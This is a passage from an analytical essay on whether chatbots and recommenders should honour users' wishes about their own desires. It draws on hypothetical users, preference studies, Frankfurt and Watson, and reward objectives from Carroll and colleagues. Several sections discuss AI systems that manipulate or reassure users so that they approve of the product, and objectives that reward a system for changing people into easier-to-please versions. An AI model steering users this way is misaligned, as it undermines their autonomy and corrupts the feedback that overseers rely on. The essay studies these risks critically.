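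Specific complaints were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. The software that searched for such requests found them for only 7% of participants and missed many indirect ones, so this is evidence about people who complain directly. It suggests asking Dana about last Tuesday's conversation and the call she didn't make, instead of how much she values "healthy relationships".

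### Asking again later

If Dana still objects several weeks later, her objection is less likely to have been a mood. However, the way a researcher asks again can make people look more consistent than they are. *PRISM-X* (2026) returned to 530 people who had described, about 22 months earlier, how they wanted an AI to behave. Of these, 92% agreed that their old answer still represented them. But they could see that answer on the screen, and keeping it took no effort, so the figure probably overstates how many would have written the same thing again.

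Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, made it harder for people to repeat earlier answers from memory. They asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' details in a different order each time. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the decision was difficult.

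Some of these people seemed to have moved to a simpler rule based on fewer facts, while others' choices varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a real change of mind but ignore changes due to tiredness or lapses of attention. They admit that choices alone don't reveal which has happened.

The chatbot may also have influenced Dana between the two surveys. If she objects in week six but not in week twelve, she may have got over passing guilt, or thought it through and decided that the chatbot suits her. Or the chatbot may have reassured her every evening that there was nothing to worry about. The designer should ask what changed her mind and, if there are many users, compare them with a group that used a less reassuring version during those weeks.

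### Offering a limit

In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, 89% of the people given a tool for limiting their use chose to use it, according to Brookings. That choice is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than a survey answer, because the limits restricted what people could do. Reduced use also led participants to report fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep over their phones.

But Dana might set a limit only because she has to get up early. It is just as hard to tell why someone declines a limit. They may be content, overconfident in their willpower, or too attached to the product to risk losing access.

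A designer could separate these motives better by offering Dana both a lock that closes the chats at ten and a setting that encourages her to phone a friend first and aims to make her enjoy those calls again. If she takes only the lock, she may just want more sleep. If she chooses the setting even though it would make the chatbot less appealing to her, she is asking for help to change what she wants. The company should offer both for free, so that her budget doesn't affect her choice. Her willingness to pay to have the whole platform removed would be a different measure, because it also depends on what other people do.

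### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

Researchers can sometimes see regret without a survey. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

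Transcripts seldom show what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could lead to any of these. After irrelevant conversations were screened out, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. On value judgments, for example, occasionally asking for the AI's opinion counts as mild, and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance counts as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a rather loose standard on a four-level scale.

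Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The potential was much more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, a category that would include Dana's, had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

To see whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On all three dimensions, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

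The researchers then picked out conversations in which something seemed to have already gone wrong. In about 50 of these, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own. It was above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, and most of those users expressed no regret.

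The drop in approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify harmful actions, and people who have just expressed regret are less likely to press thumbs-up. The more useful finding is that people who had adopted false beliefs kept approving. A system that waits for users to express regret will miss those who don't realise anything is wrong.

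This study measured potential and did not establish causes. It had no comparison group, and the researchers analyzed each transcript separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Users often asked for the judgments and scripts themselves, and some might have sent a worse message without Claude's help. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. The count of harmful cases is probably too low, though, because it includes only people who mentioned the consequences in the same conversation.

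The users who said "it wasn't me" disowned a message, which is different from disowning a desire. Dana may be happy with every reply she has received and still dislike having come to want such replies. Neither her ratings nor a search for regretted messages would reveal this dislike unless she happened to mention it to the chatbot.

### Mistaken reasons and respectable ones

People can also be wrong about why they want something. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people who handled email at work compare pairs of imaginary emails and choose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. Across 750 choices, people favoured help with replies that would take a lot of effort, and urgency made no overall difference. Yet when the researchers asked them to rank their reasons, urgency came first on average.

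The researchers then tried to predict the choices. A rule that weighted the reasons by the participants' rankings was right 57.7% of the time, slightly less often than one that weighted all four equally (58.9%). A rule based on the participants' behaviour was right 61.3% of the time.

Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. Lai and colleagues suggest two explanations. Urgent emails are stressful and so come to mind easily, and "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to think about it". The later reflections also covered more topics, which may explain part of the increase, but the increase is still a good reason to question people soon after the event.

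The paper calls the result a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong because urgency and effort were nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The emails were also imaginary, and the behavioural rule's weights seem to have been drawn from the same choices it was then used to predict, which would have given it an advantage.

Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from users' behaviour rather than ask them to describe their preferences. That may be good advice for deciding when to offer help with an email. It would fail for Dana, because her behaviour shows a clear preference for the chatbot, and a system that relied only on behaviour would treat her objection as a mistake. But when she says she wishes she wanted to call her friends, she is describing what she would like to want, not predicting what she will do tonight.

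She could still be wrong about the facts behind her objection. She might think the chatbot put her off her friends, when she stopped enjoying the calls because of an argument in the spring. A designer should therefore ask for her reasons and check the ones that can be checked, but should not assume that a wrong explanation makes the wish insincere.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Some users will have no higher-order preference until somebody asks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show how easily people produce answers when they have no prior preference. They used the same dataset as Chen and colleagues, in which some people had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello"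 at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a non-attitude, which is an answer that reflects no underlying opinion, from a constructed preference, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, one participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Dana might likewise approve of her chatbot when a question makes her think of it as a diary, and disapprove when the question mentions her friends. She would be sincere both times, but a designer couldn't learn from either answer what she thinks overall.

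Consistent answers can also mislead if users understand the words differently. One user may take "depending on" a chatbot to mean using it every day, while another may take it to mean being unable to cope without it. Repeating the question won't reveal this, so designers should have some users explain the question in their own words.

A "no view" option helps, because many people choose one when a survey offers it. A user who picks it may have no preference about whether to want evening chats, which Frankfurt would call being wanton about them. The designer shouldn't keep pressing that user until they object.

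### Telling a settled preference from a passing or polite one

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to last, survive a change of wording, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict the person's behavior. The last criterion needs adjusting for higher-order preferences. Dana objects to her own habit of choosing the chatbot every evening, so that habit can't count against her sincerity. A better test is what she does when she isn't tempted, such as accepting a limit in the morning or trying the setting that encourages phone calls.

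Asking users twice is an easy way to remove careless answers, but it doesn't remove answers people give because they sound respectable. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users really wish they wanted it less, and each time they are asked, they have a 90% chance of saying so. In one case, everyone else says yes by mistake 10% of the time, an error rate within the range that Keswani and colleagues found for kidney decisions. In the other, a tenth of the remaining users say yes every time because it sounds respectable, and the rest always say no.

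| Source of the false answers | Say yes when asked once | Share of them who mean it | Say yes both times | Share of them who mean it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 26% | 69% | 17% | 95% |
| Politeness | 26% | 69% | 24% | 67% |

The first survey gives the same result in both versions, but a second survey makes the positive answers much more reliable only in the careless version.

To reduce polite answers, the company can make the survey anonymous and avoid having the chatbot ask the question. The goodbyes in Kirk and colleagues' trials suggest that people are polite to these systems. The company can also ask some users whether they are glad they want the chatbot and others whether they wish they wanted it less. If large numbers in both groups say yes, many are probably agreeing with whatever they are asked.

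A designer might ask Dana twice, several weeks apart and in different words, once on a calm morning and once after a difficult day. In between, the company could tell her plainly how the product works and earns money, and offer her free help of both kinds. Her objection looks settled if she repeats it, can explain it, keeps it after learning the facts, and accepts some inconvenience to act on it. If she objects only on the morning after a very late night, the objection is more likely to be passing. If she objects in every survey but turns down all the help, the company could reasonably suspect she is being polite, though it should first check whether the help is badly designed.

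Stricter tests also exclude more people who mean what they say. In the example, asking twice misses 19% of the users who really wish they wanted the chatbot less, while asking once misses 10%. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on what the system will do with the answer. One "yes" is enough to offer Dana a reminder she can dismiss, but a lock she can't undo until morning calls for a much clearer request.

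## Deciding whether higher-order preferences should prevail

Suppose the company has good evidence that Dana's objection is a settled view, but she still opens the chatbot most evenings. Whether her objection should change what the chatbot does is a moral question that more survey data won't answer.

The argument that it should runs as follows:

- Dana disowns her desire to turn to the chatbot before her friends.
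- A desire that someone disowns is not fully their own, even while they act on it.
- A company that claims to serve people should act on the desires that are fully theirs.
- By feeding Dana's desire for the chatbot, the company acts on a desire that isn't fully hers, and so works against her authority over her own life.

If this argument is right, the company should stop feeding the desire, however often she opens the app. Philosophers have disputed each step, especially the claim that a disowned desire is not fully one's own.

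### Why a second-order want should count for more

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, defended that claim by denying that a desire automatically gives someone a reason to satisfy it. "What it gives him is a problem", since he must decide whether to accept the desire as his own or reject it. Frankfurt imagined a sudden urge to kill his beloved son. Firing a pistol would satisfy the urge, but he thought it absurd to say that this gave him a weak reason to fire, outweighed by his love for his son. He thought it gave him no reason at all. He compared a rejected desire that still moves someone to act to a tyrant, who has power but no legitimate authority.

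In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked what gives a higher-order desire its authority, since it is just one more desire in the conflict. Dana might not even care which of her second-order desires wins, in which case she would be a wanton one level up. A third-order desire could settle the matter only if something gave it authority too. Frankfurt (1971) had answered that a decisive commitment settles it, but Watson called this arbitrary.

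*Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) traces how Frankfurt revised his answer twice. In 1987 he conceded that a desire doesn't have authority just because it is of a higher order, and he compared committing to a desict with checking a sum. Someone could keep checking forever, but they can reasonably stop once they have no doubt left, because they expect any further check to give the same result. In 1992 he replaced the decision to commit with a state he called satisfaction. On this view, people are wholehearted about a desire when their higher-order desires don't conflict and they have no interest in changing things. This requires no further attitude, so the series of higher-order desires ends there.

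This stops the regress, but Rostbøll objects that someone who has no interest in change looks a lot like the wanton, who doesn't care either. An addict might be satisfied only because his second-order desire has adapted to a craving he can't resist. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, adds that depression or boredom could produce the same satisfaction. Frankfurt's best reply was that the lack of interest in change must come from the person's own understanding and evaluation of their condition. But it is hard to see how people could evaluate themselves without forming some further attitude, which would restart the regress.

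Watson offered a better solution by distinguishing wanting something from valuing it. A person's values, on his account, are the principles and ends they would defend when calm and not deceiving themselves. People deciding what to do usually ask which action is most worth doing, and seldom which of their desires they would like to act on. Dana wants to want the phone call because she already thinks that relying on old friends, and letting them rely on her, is a better way to live. Her higher-order preference then has authority because it reflects what she values, so a designer should give it less weight if she can't say what she values about the alternative.

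This repairs the argument but also weakens its conclusion. Watson noted that what people want can differ from what they value in two ways. Sometimes they see no value in what they want, as when a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. More often, they see some value in it but want it more strongly than they think it deserves. Dana's case is of the second kind, since she would readily admit that comfort after a bad day is worth having, even from a chatbot. Frankfurt gives the urge to kill no standing, so his treatment of it doesn't fit her desire for the chatbot. Her values support putting the chatbot below her friends but not ruling it out.

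### Ideals that people admire but don't live by

Dana might also be wrong that she disowns the desire. People like to think well of themselves, and the philosopher David Velleman argued that Frankfurt's account mistakes a person's ideal self-image for the person. Peeters illustrates this with a student who envies a rival's better grade. The student identifies with his wish to congratulate the rival and treats his spite as alien. A less flattering explanation is that the spite is still his, and he disowns it because he wants to be seen, and to see himself, as a good loser.

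The best reply is that a value must have some influence on the person who holds it. According to Watson, if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, that would count against its being theirs. Dana passes this test if she sometimes starts to dial, or feels the pull to, even if she doesn't win the struggle.

Frankfurt gives a second way to tell. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the desire disappears. But people who care about something want to go on wanting it, and they try to revive the desire if it fades. Dana's complaint is that a desire has faded, so it matters whether she tries to bring it back.

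She may find that she can't. Frankfurt thought that people cannot start or stop loving something just by deciding to. Dana may no longer care much about these two friends and only wish she did. In that case, the company could still reasonably offer her help, but it would have weaker grounds for making the chatbot harder to use, because it would be protecting a life she admires but may no longer want.

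### Wants that someone has learned to be ashamed of

A sincere higher-order preference can still come from a bad source. Consider Sam, a hypothetical student who is attracted to men and grew up in a church that taught him this was a corruption. He enjoys television series about gay couples and wishes he didn't. He sets his feed to hide these shows and asks his AI assistant to help him stop wanting to watch them. He has wanted this change for years and has given up a good deal for it.

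On Frankfurt's view, how Sam came to reject his desire makes no difference, because what counts is our "current effort to define and to manage ourselves". If Sam is wholehearted, his rejection has the same authority as Dana's. Most people who think there is nothing wrong with Sam's attraction will find that hard to accept.

Their worry belongs to a wider debate about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named the mechanism after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. According to Elster, people do this without noticing, to escape the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who put up with having no clean water or electricity until an education programme led them to demand both. In *Adaptive preferences and women's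 options* (2001), she argued that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

That debate is mostly about first-order preferences, but people can adapt their higher-order preferences too. Sam can't act on his attraction without losing his family, so disowning the attraction may hurt less. Businesses can profit from the same process. A diet company does better if people are ashamed of enjoying bread, and a company that sells a screen-time blocker does better if people are ashamed of enjoying their phones.

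One reply is that shame is different from values. Watson describes people who were raised to think divorce is always wrong and still recoil from it, although they no longer see any reason to stay married. Their aversion comes only from their upbringing and, like hunger, is separate from their judgment. If Sam feels guilty about his attraction but doesn't believe, when he considers it calmly, that it is wrong, his guilt has no special authority. This reply helps with many real cases, but it fails if Sam does believe his attraction is wrong.

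*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) offers another reply, arguing that many adaptive preferences are rational. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up chess and comes to love it has adapted to what is possible, and her new preference doesn't need correcting. The paper separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them. That test works for the runner, but it is close to circular for Sam, because his upbringing may have distorted his appraisal.

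So testing only Sam's present attitudes won't distinguish him from someone who has thought freely about celibacy and chosen it. A designer who wants to treat them differently must look at how the attitude formed or appeal to some standard outside the person's attitudes. Designers should be careful not to apply this scrutiny only to attitudes they dislike. Dana also learned to admire friendship from other people, and as Hayek said of tastes, having learned something from others doesn't discredit it. It is more worrying if the person was never free to question what they learned.

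### When the system changes the higher-order preference

Dana's chatbot could also weaken her objection. Each evening it might tell her, kindly, that guilt about friends is only a habit that other people taught her. After a month she might agree, and the company would then have a user who wants the chatbot and is happy to want it. Ashton and Franklin raise the same possibility for recommenders but leave open how easy this would be.

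The problem gets worse as higher-order preferences gain authority. The company can leave Dana's higher-order preference alone if nobody pays attention to it, but if the company must obey that preference, it has a strong commercial reason to influence it. The philosophical tests described so far offer little protection, because they examine attitudes that the company may already have changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), someone could in principle brainwash a person into endorsing a motive, and even make each endorsement respond sensibly to reasons.

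The natural reply is that people can bribe voters too, and we respond by protecting elections rather than ignoring the result. A company could rely on what Dana said before the chatbot began reassuring her, but that would hold her to her old view even if she had good reasons for changing it. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developers train the chatbot to satisfy Charlie's initial preferences, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

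A better question is what changed Dana's mind. If she talked it over with her sister, or noticed that her friends never asked about her, the company should accept her new view. If the product's nightly reassurance changed her mind, her new approval is poor evidence that the company has done nothing wrong, because the company obtained it through the conduct in question. Her preferences about how her own preferences change matter here, especially any she expressed before the reassurance started. Still, it is difficult to tell these causes apart for a single user, so a company would do better to keep its chatbot from arguing about whether people should use it.

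### Overruling the person who is choosing now

Suppose the chatbot refuses to open at nine on a bad evening because Dana said three weeks ago that she wished she wanted it less. The company is then telling an adult who asked for something legal and mostly harmless that she doesn't really want it. This is less open than ordinary paternalism, in which the company would admit that it was imposing its own judgment on her.

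The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy strengthens the objection by pointing out that a person can govern herself now while defying constraints she set earlier, and even while rejecting the long-term values behind them. Weak-willed people also authorise what they do, although they think they have good reason to do otherwise. If Dana breaks a resolution, the choice is still hers in a way that a muscle spasm isn't. This is a problem for the claim that a company should act only on desires that are fully a person's own, because acting on a desire may be enough to make it hers in the sense that matters to other people.

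Defenders can answer that the company would be enforcing Dana's standard, not its own. They can also point to a kind of desire Watson described, which affects a person's judgment only while it lasts. During that time the person sincerely thinks the thing worth doing, but they thought otherwise beforehand and will regret it afterwards. If Dana approves of her chatbot only between nine and midnight, her approval is weaker evidence of her values than the view she holds for the rest of the day.

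That is a good reason to be wary of what she says at nine, but it doesn't establish that her morning judgment is always right. On a calm morning, Dana may have forgotten how lonely a bad evening is, or how it feels when neither friend picks up. If her calm preferences always prevail, they will sometimes override what she wants when she is in trouble.

The objection is strongest when the company refuses a direct request, and much weaker when the company just doesn't prompt the user. If the chatbot doesn't message Dana at nine, nobody has overruled her, and she can still open it.

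### Other standards a designer could use

A designer might give up on higher-order preferences and judge the chatbot in some other way. Several standards have serious defenders, and they give different answers for Dana and Sam:

| Standard | Dana's chatbot | Sam's request to hide gay romance |
|---|---|---|
| Present choice: what does the person choose now? | Talk to her whenever she opens it | Hide the series when he asks, show them when he searches |
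| Higher-order preference: which desire does the person want to have? | Favour her friends | Hide them |
| Welfare: what makes the person's life go better? | Depends on whether the chats or the calls do her more good | Probably favour the desire over the shame |
| History: how did the preference form? | Depends on whether hidden steering created her desire | Doubtful, if he was never free to question what he learned |
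| Fully informed preference: what would the person want with all the facts and a clear head? | Probably her friends, unless they are poor listeners | Probably to lose the shame, though nobody can be sure |
| Objective goods: what is worth having, whatever the person thinks? | Friendship favours the calls | Love and self-respect favour the desire |

What users choose now is the easiest standard to follow and the hardest to abuse openly. But a company can change what people choose, as the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed, and then cite those choices as permission.

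Nearly everyone thinks welfare matters, but it often doesn't settle which preference should prevail. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people who used warm and cold versions of an AI ended with the same emotional health. If only welfare counted, Dana would have no valid complaint unless the chatbot was also bad for her. Many people would think she had one anyway, much as a person can object to someone redecorating their house even if it looks better.

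Historical standards, which judge a desire by how it formed, deal best with manipulation. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts historical accounts, such as John Christman's and Alfred Mele's, with accounts such as Frankfurt's, which answer the regress by appealing to the structure of a person's desires. Christman's test is roughly whether people would have resisted the way a desire developed if they had attended to it with a clear head. Mele imagines two professors with the same devotion to their work. Ann developed hers over many years, while Beth acquired hers overnight because a dean who wanted more publications secretly had her brainwashed. Both are wholehearted, but it seems wrong to say that Beth governs herself as Ann does.

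It is hard to say which influences spoil a preference's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very hard to distinguish reasoning that makes people self-governing from reasoning that undermines their self-government, unless we already assume what self-government is. Everyone's reasoning has causes they didn't choose. A designer can still use the test in clear cases, such as a company secretly trying to make its product harder to give up.

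Full information would correct many mistakes, including any false belief Dana has about how well the chatbot understands her. Frankfurt allowed that his theory could be extended to things people would care about if they were properly acquainted with them. But nobody can observe what Dana would want if she were fully informed, so the company would have to guess, and it would be tempted to guess in its own favour.

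Nussbaum's approach relies on objective goods. She drew up a list of central human capabilities, things that people should be able to do and be, and used it to criticise preferences that deprivation had shaped. With such a list, we can explain why Sam's case is troubling without having to show that he secretly disagrees with his church. But the approach also gives somebody the power to decide what goes on the list. A government answerable to voters may have some claim to that power, but a company that sells companionship has very little.

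Higher-order preferences have a practical advantage over most of these alternatives, because Dana can state hers and correct the company if it gets them wrong. But none of the standards is reliable enough to use alone. They tend to fail in different cases, so a designer can be fairly confident when several lead to the same conclusion. For example, they rule out a chatbot that secretly tries to make Dana's friends seem dull.

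### Alice and her later selves

People also change, so what they want at one time can conflict with what they want at another. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better by refusing any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

Alice's second request may come from a craving that she would still rather not have. Ashton and Franklin think that higher-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, and note that walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat without changing their wish to be healthy. Or Alice may have recovered, or decided that she prefers a shorter life with burgers to a longer one without. If the assistant still followed her first request then, it would be holding her to a view she no longer has.

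In a second version of the story, the developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the earlier or the later Alice should have authority. We can't settle this by arithmetic, because the same numbers fitted both Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's welcome nudges to exercise.

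Asking the earlier self doesn't always settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then find that he disliked the life. Derek would approve of the influence beforehand and regret it afterward, the reverse of what happens to Alice when the assistant soothes her.

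Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Someone who wants to go swimming this afternoon usually wants it only if they will still feel like it, whereas Derek wants to be a poet whether or not he goes on wanting it. Alice told the system to refuse any future request because she expected to change her mind in the evening, so her instruction was unconditional in this sense. A designer can ask directly, "If you later stop minding, should we still do this?" The answer shows what the earlier Alice wanted, but it doesn't establish that she may bind her later self indefinitely.

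L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises the further problem that people sometimes can't know in advance what they are agreeing to. Becoming a parent, for example, teaches people what parenthood is like in a way no description could, and may change what they care about most. Ashton and Franklin mention chronic illness as an experience that can change higher-order preferences. Paul's argument limits what their idea of asking users first can achieve. Someone who has never confided in an AI every night for a year can agree to try it, but can't be sure what they will think of it by the end. Six weeks with a chatbot is probably not transformative in this sense, so Dana's earlier view of her friendships still deserves consideration.

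In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves and combining what they value. For Alice's burger, a simple version would be

$$V = w_{\text{past}}\,d_{\text{past}} + w_{\text{now}}\,d_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{future}}\,d_{\text{future}}$$

Each $d$ is how much better that self thinks refusing would be than ordering, and each $w$ is the weight that self receives. If $V$ is positive, the assistant should refuse. Suppose past Alice favors refusing by 6, present Alice favors ordering the burger by 4, and next week's Alice would favor the refusal by 3.

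| Weights (past, now, future) | What future Alice thinks | $V$ | Assistant should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Glad it refused (+3) | 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.9 = 0.1 | Refuse, barely |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | Glad it refused (+3) | 0.6 − 2.4 + 0.9 = −0.9 | Order |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Sorry it refused, after weeks of soothing (−3) | 1.2 − 2.0 − 0.9 = −1.7 | Order |

A small change in the weights reverses the verdict, and probably no one can measure the three selves' feelings on one scale. The last row is more troubling for AI because an assistant that talks to Alice every day can help shape her future self, which she would have to predict if she were deciding for herself. Giving weight to future selves therefore rewards the assistant for producing one who approves. A designer who uses weights should exclude, as far as possible, any change in Alice that came from the assistant's steering.

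Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one right answer about what is best for a person who changes. But they are hopeful, because people manage to help friends and relatives acceptably without a theory of this. A friend who had promised to keep Alice off burgers would probably remind her of the promise, ask what had changed, and then let her order.

### A veto, a reason or a limit on influence

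The friend's behaviour suggests that people can take a higher-order preference seriously without always enforcing it. The claim that it should prevail comes in three strengths:

- As a veto, it forbids the system to serve a desire the person disowns, even if they ask.
- As a defeasible reason, it counts in favour of what the person wants to want, but other considerations can outweigh it.
- As a limit on influence, it forbids the system to create, strengthen or exploit the disowned desire, and leaves the person free to act on it.

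| | Dana wishes she wanted her friends | Sam wishes he weren't drawn to men |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The chatbot won't talk to her on a bad evening | The feed hides gay romance even when he searches for it |
| Defeasible reason | It suggests a friend first, then talks to her if she still wants to | The feed hides the series by default, and the assistant weighs his request for help against the likely harm |
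| Limit on influence | It sends no prompts to come back and doesn't flatter her, but it talks when she opens it | The feed doesn't push the series at him and doesn't feed his shame either |

The veto is too strong as a general rule. It suits someone who sees no value in what they desire, and Dana does see some. It also lets a company refuse people based on its own reading of their deeper wishes. If Dana chooses a lock that closes the chats at ten, the company should enforce it because she knowingly agreed to that restriction. Her general wish to want the chatbot less isn't such an agreement. She should also be able to cancel the lock, perhaps with a delay until the next morning so that she can't do it during a craving. The same goes for Alice, who did ask for refusals. Her assistant could decline the first burger, or at least make her wait, but it shouldn't still be refusing months after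 she has calmly withdrawn the instruction.

Treating Dana's wish as a reason that can be outweighed is closer to how a good friend would treat it. The wish matters more if it is strong and settled, and less on an evening when neither friend is free and she is very upset. But somebody has to do the weighing, and the company has a stake in the result. From outside, it would be hard to tell whether a judgment was made carefully or to suit the company.

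The limit on influence is less demanding, and the objections weaken it less. If a bartender's regular customer is trying to cut down, serving him when he comes in may or may not be wrong, but texting him at six every evening to say that his usual seat is free is plainly worse. We can see that without deciding whether his desire to drink or his desire to cut down reflects his true self. Likewise, the company doesn't need a theory of authority to stop strengthening a desire that Dana has told it she doesn't want. She loses nothing she asked for, and if her wish to be rid of the desire turns out to be an idle ideal, holding back will have deprived her of very little.

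This limit has weaknesses too. Every reply has some influence, and a chatbot that is merely kind and always available may strengthen Dana's habit without any trick. The limit also does little to help her once she has the desire, and she wants more than a chatbot that stops making things worse. The most defensible position combines the claims. The company should have a firm duty to observe the limit on influence once it knows that someone rejects a desire. Beyond that, the person's wish not to have the desire is a reason to offer help, which they can refuse. A veto should require the person's explicit and reversible request.

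The feed should do as Sam asks and stop recommending series about gay couples, even though they might have helped him see himself differently, as Netflix and Spotify apparently helped Ellie House. Otherwise, companies could keep pushing what users reject whenever they judged the rejection to be mere shame, and a gambling company could very easily justify that judgment to itself.

His other request is different because he wants the assistant to help him get rid of his attraction. A limit on the assistant's influence doesn't require the assistant to help. If his wish counts as a reason to help, the assistant has to weigh it against the harm that attempts to suppress sexual orientation have done, and against the doubts about how he came to reject the desire. The assistant should decline and explain why. It can tell him openly that many people with his upbringing, including religious people,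 have come to think differently, though he is free to disagree. If he later searches for one of the hidden series, the feed should show it and ask him on another day whether he still wants the filter.

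## Writing the limit so that a system can follow it

A company can instruct both its engineers and its chatbot not to strengthen desires that users reject, but someone still has to specify what counts as strengthening a desire, how much is too much, and what baseline to compare it with. They also have to decide whose answer settles whether the user rejects the desire. This is the hardest part, because the user's answer can change while the system is running.

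### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system whose user can change. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the user scores the system's actions. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what the system does at step $t$, and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. The totals are for ten steps with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until exposure to them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. "800 v. 100" means that exposing him at every step scores 800 and leaving him alone scores 100.

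| Objective | Formula | Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: the person at each step scores that step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | 800 v. 100: expose him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward: the person at the end scores everything | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | 1,000 v. 100: expose him | Ignores everyone who objected earlier |
| Initial reward: the person at the start scores everything | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | −1,000 v. 100: leave him alone | Locks in old preferences |
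| Natural shifts: the person they would have become without the system scores each step | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta(t)$ | −1,000 v. 100: leave him alone | Assumes that people develop well without help |
| Constrained real-time reward: as real-time reward, but preferences must develop just as they would without the system | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, with $P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi_0)$ | Exposure not allowed | Rules out welcome changes too |
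| Myopic reward: the system considers only the current step | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | −100 v. 10: leave him alone | Serves clickbait, and feeds Bob conspiracies if he already likes them |
| Privileged reward: one chosen version of the person scores everything | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | −1,000 v. 100 if natural Bob scores, 1,000 v. −1,000 if the conspiracy theorist does | Somebody has to choose the version |
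| Unambiguous desirability: every version must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | $U_\theta(\pi) \ge U_\theta(\pi_0)$ for every $\theta$ | Natural Bob objects: leave him alone | Often permits nothing else |

In the last formula, $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that a person in state $\theta$ expects to give policy $\pi$. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another.

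Real-time and final reward both let the changed Bob do some of the scoring, so the system gains by changing him. Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person dislikes. To adapt an example from Carroll and colleagues, suppose Dana gives 5 points to an evening without notifications and 0 to an evening with them. The day after a notification, she scores more generously, giving 25 to an evening without notifications and 20 to an evening with them. Both versions of Dana prefer evenings without notifications. But over ten evenings, a system that sends one every night except the last scores 185, and a system that sends none scores 50.

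Judging outcomes by the preferences of one fixed version of the person removes that incentive but creates others. Under initial reward, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn what he wants, the system keeps showing him conspiracies. If something else brings him back to his old views, the system tries to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Regular retraining may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask to stay one.

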